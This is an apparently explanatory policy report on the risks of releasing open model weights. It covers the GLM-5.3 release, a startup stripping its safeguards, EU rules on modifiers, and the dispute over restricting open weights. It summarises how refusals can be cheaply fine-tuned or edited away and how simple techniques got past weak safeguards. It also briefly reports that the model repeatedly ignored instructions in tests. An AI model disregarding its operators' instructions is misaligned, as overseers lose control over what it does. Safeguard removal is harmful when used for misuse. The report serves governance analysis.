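### Tracking altered copies

Once the weights are public, a developer can try to track the versions people make from them. Hugging Face lists those whose creators have named the original model. In early September 2026, GLM-5.3's page showed 410,074 downloads over the past month but only three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, according to Z.AI's model card. Most downloaders probably ran the model unchanged, and many downloads may be repeats, but the list would also miss altered copies that people kept private or sold access to from their own servers.

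Other methods work even if people don't declare what they did. A researcher can compare the weights of two models to infer whether one descends from the other. A developer can also build in a fingerprint before release, for example by training M to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a company sells a model that gives the same answer, that model probably comes from M. Watermarks similarly leave a detectable pattern in the weights or in the model's output text.

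Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat these provenance methods with some effort, though the methods make anonymous misuse harder. Further training might erase a fingerprint, and the owner of a private copy can refuse to let anyone query it. A fingerprint also identifies the model rather than the user. If investigators found that a criminal had used a copy of M, they couldn't tell from the fingerprint who had altered it or where the other copies were.

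Tracking altered versions of the model is more useful for measurement. The developer can download the most popular ones, run the dangerous-capability tests on them and add the highest score to its indicators. This may reveal a new fine-tuning method before attackers have used it widely.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on the German AI website KIberblick, reports that the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, and that the company wanted to strengthen its protections before releasing them. Z.AI gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the most sensitive hacking functions were at first available only to partners and verified users.

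The weights came out two weeks later. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the following Monday an American startup launched a version with many of the safeguards removed. The startup had edited the weights directly and claimed that the model's reasoning and coding abilities were unchanged.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the weights became public |
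|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3 and begins limited access | – |
| 28 August | Z.AI publishes the weights | 0 |
| 31 August | A startup launches a version with many safeguards removed | 3 |
| 17 September | A US government centre publishes its assessment of the model's hacking ability | 20 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its tests of the model's safeguards | 32 |
| 29 October | News reports describe complex simulated attacks by the model | 62 |

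#### What the delay achieved

The two-week delay gave security partners a chance to find and repair flaws before attackers could download the model, but it is hard to tell how much they accomplished. According to Axios, Z.AI said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Those figures don't measure what partners achieved during the delay, because Z.AI published them on the day it announced GLM-5.3 and they cover its GLM models together.

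Anthropic gave defenders more time with Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model with similar abilities, by restricting it to trusted organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They describe the restricted release as a head start that ended when models such as GLM-5.3 arrived, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even a long head start protects people only if someone fixes the flaws and users install the fixes.

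Limiting access hinders defenders outside the programme. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. An open-weight model can be useful in such an emergency because its user doesn't have to persuade a provider that the work is legitimate.

Z.AI also used the delay for two weeks of extra safety evaluation, according to a report on the Chinese news site iFeng (2026). The resulting safeguards seem to have been weak. Simple techniques usually got past them but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models, according to Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic. Stronger refusals would have made casual misuse harder, but probably wouldn't have stopped the startup from editing them out.

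#### What it couldn't do

Z.AI acknowledged in its announcement that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. Its verified-user programme could restrict people who used its own service, but anyone with enough hardware could avoid it by running the weights themselves, and the startup's customers could avoid it without that hardware.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic can tighten these rules after a bad report. Z.AI's licence requires a security review only of organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service, so this requirement would rarely affect a startup.

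Much of the outside evidence also came too late to influence the release. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions.

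A longer delay before the release of GLM-5.3's weights would have allowed some of this testing to happen beforehand. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after that model's release. If a similar assessment of GLM-5.3 had begun on the day of its announcement and taken as long, it would have finished about a week after the weights became public.

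## What laws and company frameworks require for modified models

A startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 with many safeguards removed. In principle, either the startup or Z.AI, which trained the model, could have been legally responsible for that version. The European Union's test for dividing responsibility between original developers and modifiers depends mainly on how much computing power the modification used, and removing safeguards uses very little.

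### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places most duties for a model on its provider, meaning the person or organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

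The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this gap. In the full text, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, it uses the training computation for the modification, $C_{\text{mod}}$, and for the original model, $C_{\text{orig}}$:

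$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}.$$

A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of $10^{25}$ if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ otherwise. The new provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must document only the changes and the data used to make them. The new provider of a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for that class and must notify the Commission.

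Suppose M has 100 billion weights and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. At six calculations per weight for every token, training took $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ calculations, so M falls into the systemic-risk class. The threshold for a modifier is a third of M's training total, or $4 \times 10^{24}$ calculations. The costs below assume the same rented chips, at $3 an hour.

| Change to M | Training computation | Share of the threshold | Cost |
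|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals with 1.5 million tokens of examples | $9 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.00002% | $2 |
| Teaching M a filtered-out subject with 300 million tokens | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.0045% | $375 |
| Just reaching the threshold | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | 100% | $8.3 million |
| A start-up's $20 million of training for designing medicines | $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 240% | $20 million |

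The start-up would become a provider if it put its model on the EU market, but someone who then spent a few dollars removing that model's refusals would not, at least by this measure. Editing the weights directly involves no training, so it would barely count.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous changes need hardly any computing. There is some room for a different reading, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission's underlying principle covers changes that greatly increase a model's systemic risk, as removing M's refusals could. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it defines by the one-third test. The guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and only the EU's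 Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A lower threshold would also have drawbacks. It could make the accountancy firm a provider for training M on 5,000 harmless questions, yet fail to cover an attacker who altered M in private and put nothing on the market.

The guidelines leave much of the responsibility for small changes with the original developer. The Commission justifies shifting duties to large-scale modifiers partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how large changes will affect systemic risk, which implies that developers should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Developers can't use their safeguards to keep a model out of the systemic-risk class, but they can use them to meet the duties that come with it. Releasing a model as open source doesn't exempt them from those duties either.

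Hosted fine-tuning may be simpler. The Commission regards control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified a model, so if the accountancy firm supplies the data but M's developer trains and keeps the weights, the developer may count as the modifier. The tuned version would then be part of the same model, which the developer must keep assessing throughout its life.

Smaller models can fall outside most of these duties. The smaller Olmo 3 model took about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ calculations to train, enough to count as general-purpose but only a fortieth of the threshold for systemic risk. Unless the Commission classifies such a model as posing systemic risk, neither its developer nor someone who alters it with little computation has a duty to assess systemic risk from altered versions.

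### Rules that depend on use

Other EU rules apply to AI systems, the finished products that businesses build around models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a business may become the provider of a system if its changes make that system high-risk. A scaffold could make a system high-risk without altering M's weights. For example, if an employer connected M to a recruitment database and used M's scores as the main basis for choosing applicants, that would be a high-risk use under draft Commission guidance.

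The high-risk rules aren't yet in force. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an EU law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027, and the rules for safety components in certain regulated products until 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban includes putting a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. A business that removed an image model's safeguards and sold the result could therefore violate the ban, however little computing the change took.

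Product liability may cover some of the remaining cases. Gomes notes that businesses deploying modified models can be liable under the EU's revised product liability rules. The risk of liability gives companies a reason to test what they sell, but it has little effect on anonymous uploaders or criminals using private copies.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign it can show compliance in other ways. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chairs of the drafting group expected the chapter to cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

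Many of the commitments resemble parts of M's safety case:

| Part of M's safety case | What companies commit to under the Code |
|---|---|
| Versions covered | Assessing the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions |
| Elicitation | Using at least state-of-the-art methods that match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use |
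| Safety margin | Allowing for abilities that tests missed, later improvements, and safeguards that people get around or switch off |
| Safeguards | Making them "sufficiently robust" against pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the company releases the model |
| Expiry | Listing foreseeable conditions that would undermine the case for release, and updating the case if they occur |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and extra computation per answer among the Code's examples of elicitation. A company must also report how the risks with its safeguards in place compare with those of the fully elicited model, which is close to measuring the safety gap.

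The Code doesn't set a size for the safety margin. M's developer allowed 8 points for what its tests missed and 12 for a year of progress. Another company could choose 2 and 3 and argue that these were appropriate, though it would have to explain its choice to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models.

The robustness requirement is harder to meet with open weights than with a hosted model. Given Hossain and colleagues' results, M's developer could hardly rely on refusals alone to protect an open release. It could instead argue that M isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or use measures the Code gives as examples, such as filtering training data and initially withholding the weights. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, but withdrawing or recalling it is of little use after people have downloaded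 it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives outside testers more independence than METR had when it reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. Companies normally have to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. They generally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. The Code makes an exception if a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.

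A developer that improves its own model must update its risk assessment before releasing the change. If an outsider publishes a better scaffold, as happened in M's fourth month, the developer must complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning that its safety case no longer holds. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their capabilities haven't changed or another exception applies. A six-month report alone would have arrived when M's inability claim was already failing with the new scaffold.

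The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office expects to keep relying on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when discussions aren't enough. Its advice on modifiers takes into account who controls the resulting system as well as how much they changed it. Mayer Brown's July 2026 summary still gives the 2025 threshold of $10^{23}$ calculations for a general-purpose model.

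### Company frameworks and California's law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework built around capability thresholds. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), reaching a threshold triggers stronger security and tighter controls on deployment. These frameworks work only if the companies account for post-training enhancements. Otherwise, a model could score just below a threshold in testing, then cross it when somebody builds a better scaffold.

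Outside assessors found these frameworks weak in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. One company's unexplained "safety buffer" for post-training enhancements scored 25 per cent, which fits a wider pattern of vague commitments.

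Vague promises are hard for outsiders to check. If M's developer had published its limit of 54 for the fourth month, anyone who knew M had scored 57 could have seen that a review was due. If it had promised only an "appropriate" buffer, it could have decided afterwards that 57 was still acceptable. The assessors found similar discretion in many companies' commitments to pause development. Most companies also scored near zero on plans for finding previously unknown risks, a serious gap because other people keep inventing new ways to modify models.

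These scores measure what companies wrote down, not how well they tested their models. A framework's wording alone could not guarantee testing as thorough as OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss, and a company with a detailed framework might not follow it. The assessors also mostly checked whether a commitment was present rather than whether it was good, and their scoring was partly subjective. Companies can revise their frameworks at any time, so the 2025 scores may not describe the versions in force a year later.

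California's SB-53 gives these documents some legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The assessment notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law could make a specific promise about modified models enforceable, but it may also give companies a reason to keep such promises vague.

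### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 assumes that people will probably modify an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues sort the people who could use such a model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. An open release reaches all four groups at once, and the less capable groups can use copies that the more capable ones have altered.

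This is one reason the framework recommends lower capability thresholds for open-weight models, though it doesn't specify how much lower. It recommends that developers consider together where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what they could get it to do, and how well society could cope. Two developers could follow this advice and reach different conclusions about the same model.

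The framework then sorts releases into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable for the original and for likely modified versions, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring through available feedback channels |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and by hosting platforms | Release in stages, restrict downloads, or offer a hosted service while considering whether to publish the weights |
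| Red | The model crosses a line set in advance for an unacceptable outcome | Suspend or postpone release and reassess |

If a developer publishes a model and later discovers that it belongs in the red zone, nobody can reverse the release. The framework therefore relies on measures that other people would have to take.

The framework's triggers for retesting include changes to a model's training, design, tools and form of release. A change in the form of release matters even if the weights stay the same, because the earlier results may have depended on filters and account checks. The triggers don't directly cover an outsider's new scaffold, but the Code's rules on updating reports can.

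A more serious weakness is how the framework decides how much testing a model needs. It recommends the most intensive evaluation for open models that surpass the best hosted ones, and lighter checks for those well below them. A model could be well behind the best hosted models and still be the most dangerous one that people can download and use without monitoring. Comparing it with existing open models would show whether it is. The framework partly offsets this problem by mentioning existing tools and recommending periodic reviews of cumulative risk.

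Z.AI helped write the framework and also releases open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in where the limits are set. The framework covers misuse and accidents but leaves out systems escaping human control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. It also doesn't settle who should be responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

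### The dispute over restricting open weights

Toh and Jain argue that the most capable models should never be available for public download, because their developers would lose control of them and nobody would have to repeat the original safety tests on altered copies.

One proposal would create three tiers of access. Models for learning would be openly available, those for research and development would have controls that increased with capability, and frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations. A regulator or independent body would assign each system to the highest tier indicated by its capability, autonomy, field of use or safety record. These tiers would be difficult to apply to open-weight models, because a system's autonomy depends partly on its scaffold. After a regulator had put a chatbot in the middle tier, a user could add a scaffold that turned it into a highly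 autonomous agent.

Gomes objects that restrictions may move risky activity elsewhere instead of preventing it. If companies in one country stop publishing weights, people can use models from another country or circulate copies privately. Evasion of hardware controls and workplace bans provides suggestive evidence for this. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither finding shows how many people would obtain dangerous models if open releases stopped.

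Restrictions would also concentrate power. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters, and China about 15 per cent. A country without such resources can still adapt an open model to its language and run it on local computers. If access were vetted, the country might need permission from a foreign company, and perhaps a foreign regulator, to use the best models.

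Open weights allow scrutiny that a hosted service usually doesn't. Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders can check a developer's claims, study a model's internal activity and attack it with the same tools a criminal would use. Most experiments that showed how fine-tuning damages refusals depended on this access. But many used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, which Toh and Jain's proposal might well leave open. Their proposal would also give auditors special access to restricted models. Independent researchers who couldn't get that access would lose the most, particularly if the largest models fail in ways that small ones don't.

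Gomes argues that restricting open weights does not address the weaknesses of hosted fine-tuning, and cites Qi and colleagues' cheap attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke access. Later evidence partly supports both sides. Egler and colleagues' best auditor missed many attacks, but a provider that discovers one later can still switch off the altered model.

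Gomes would prefer to regulate computing hardware, for example by having chips keep a verifiable record of what they run and limiting the computing available to unverified jobs. This could help detect large training runs, but it is much less suited to detecting the removal of safeguards, which took about 38 minutes on one chip in M's case. A limit low enough to catch that would also affect much ordinary work. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without the new features would remain in use and that the approach raises civil liberties problems.

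*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a middle position in which developers could publish weights only if they had credible evidence that they could effectively reduce the risks. This puts the burden of proof on developers. A 2024 US government report cited by Toh and Jain instead put it on those who favor restrictions, concluding that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. The report also recommended building the capacity to monitor open weights and to act if the evidence changed.

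The choice matters most when the evidence is incomplete. M's developer originally forecast that the model would stay below the danger threshold for 20 months after an open release, but the new scaffold in the fourth month would have cut that to about six. The release could not be undone. Under Özcan and colleagues' approach, the developer would need evidence about what happens once M crosses the threshold. If regulators instead wait for proof of harm, they may get it only after the weights have spread. A strict rule in one country would still have limited effect if developers elsewhere published equally capable models. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to release a model.
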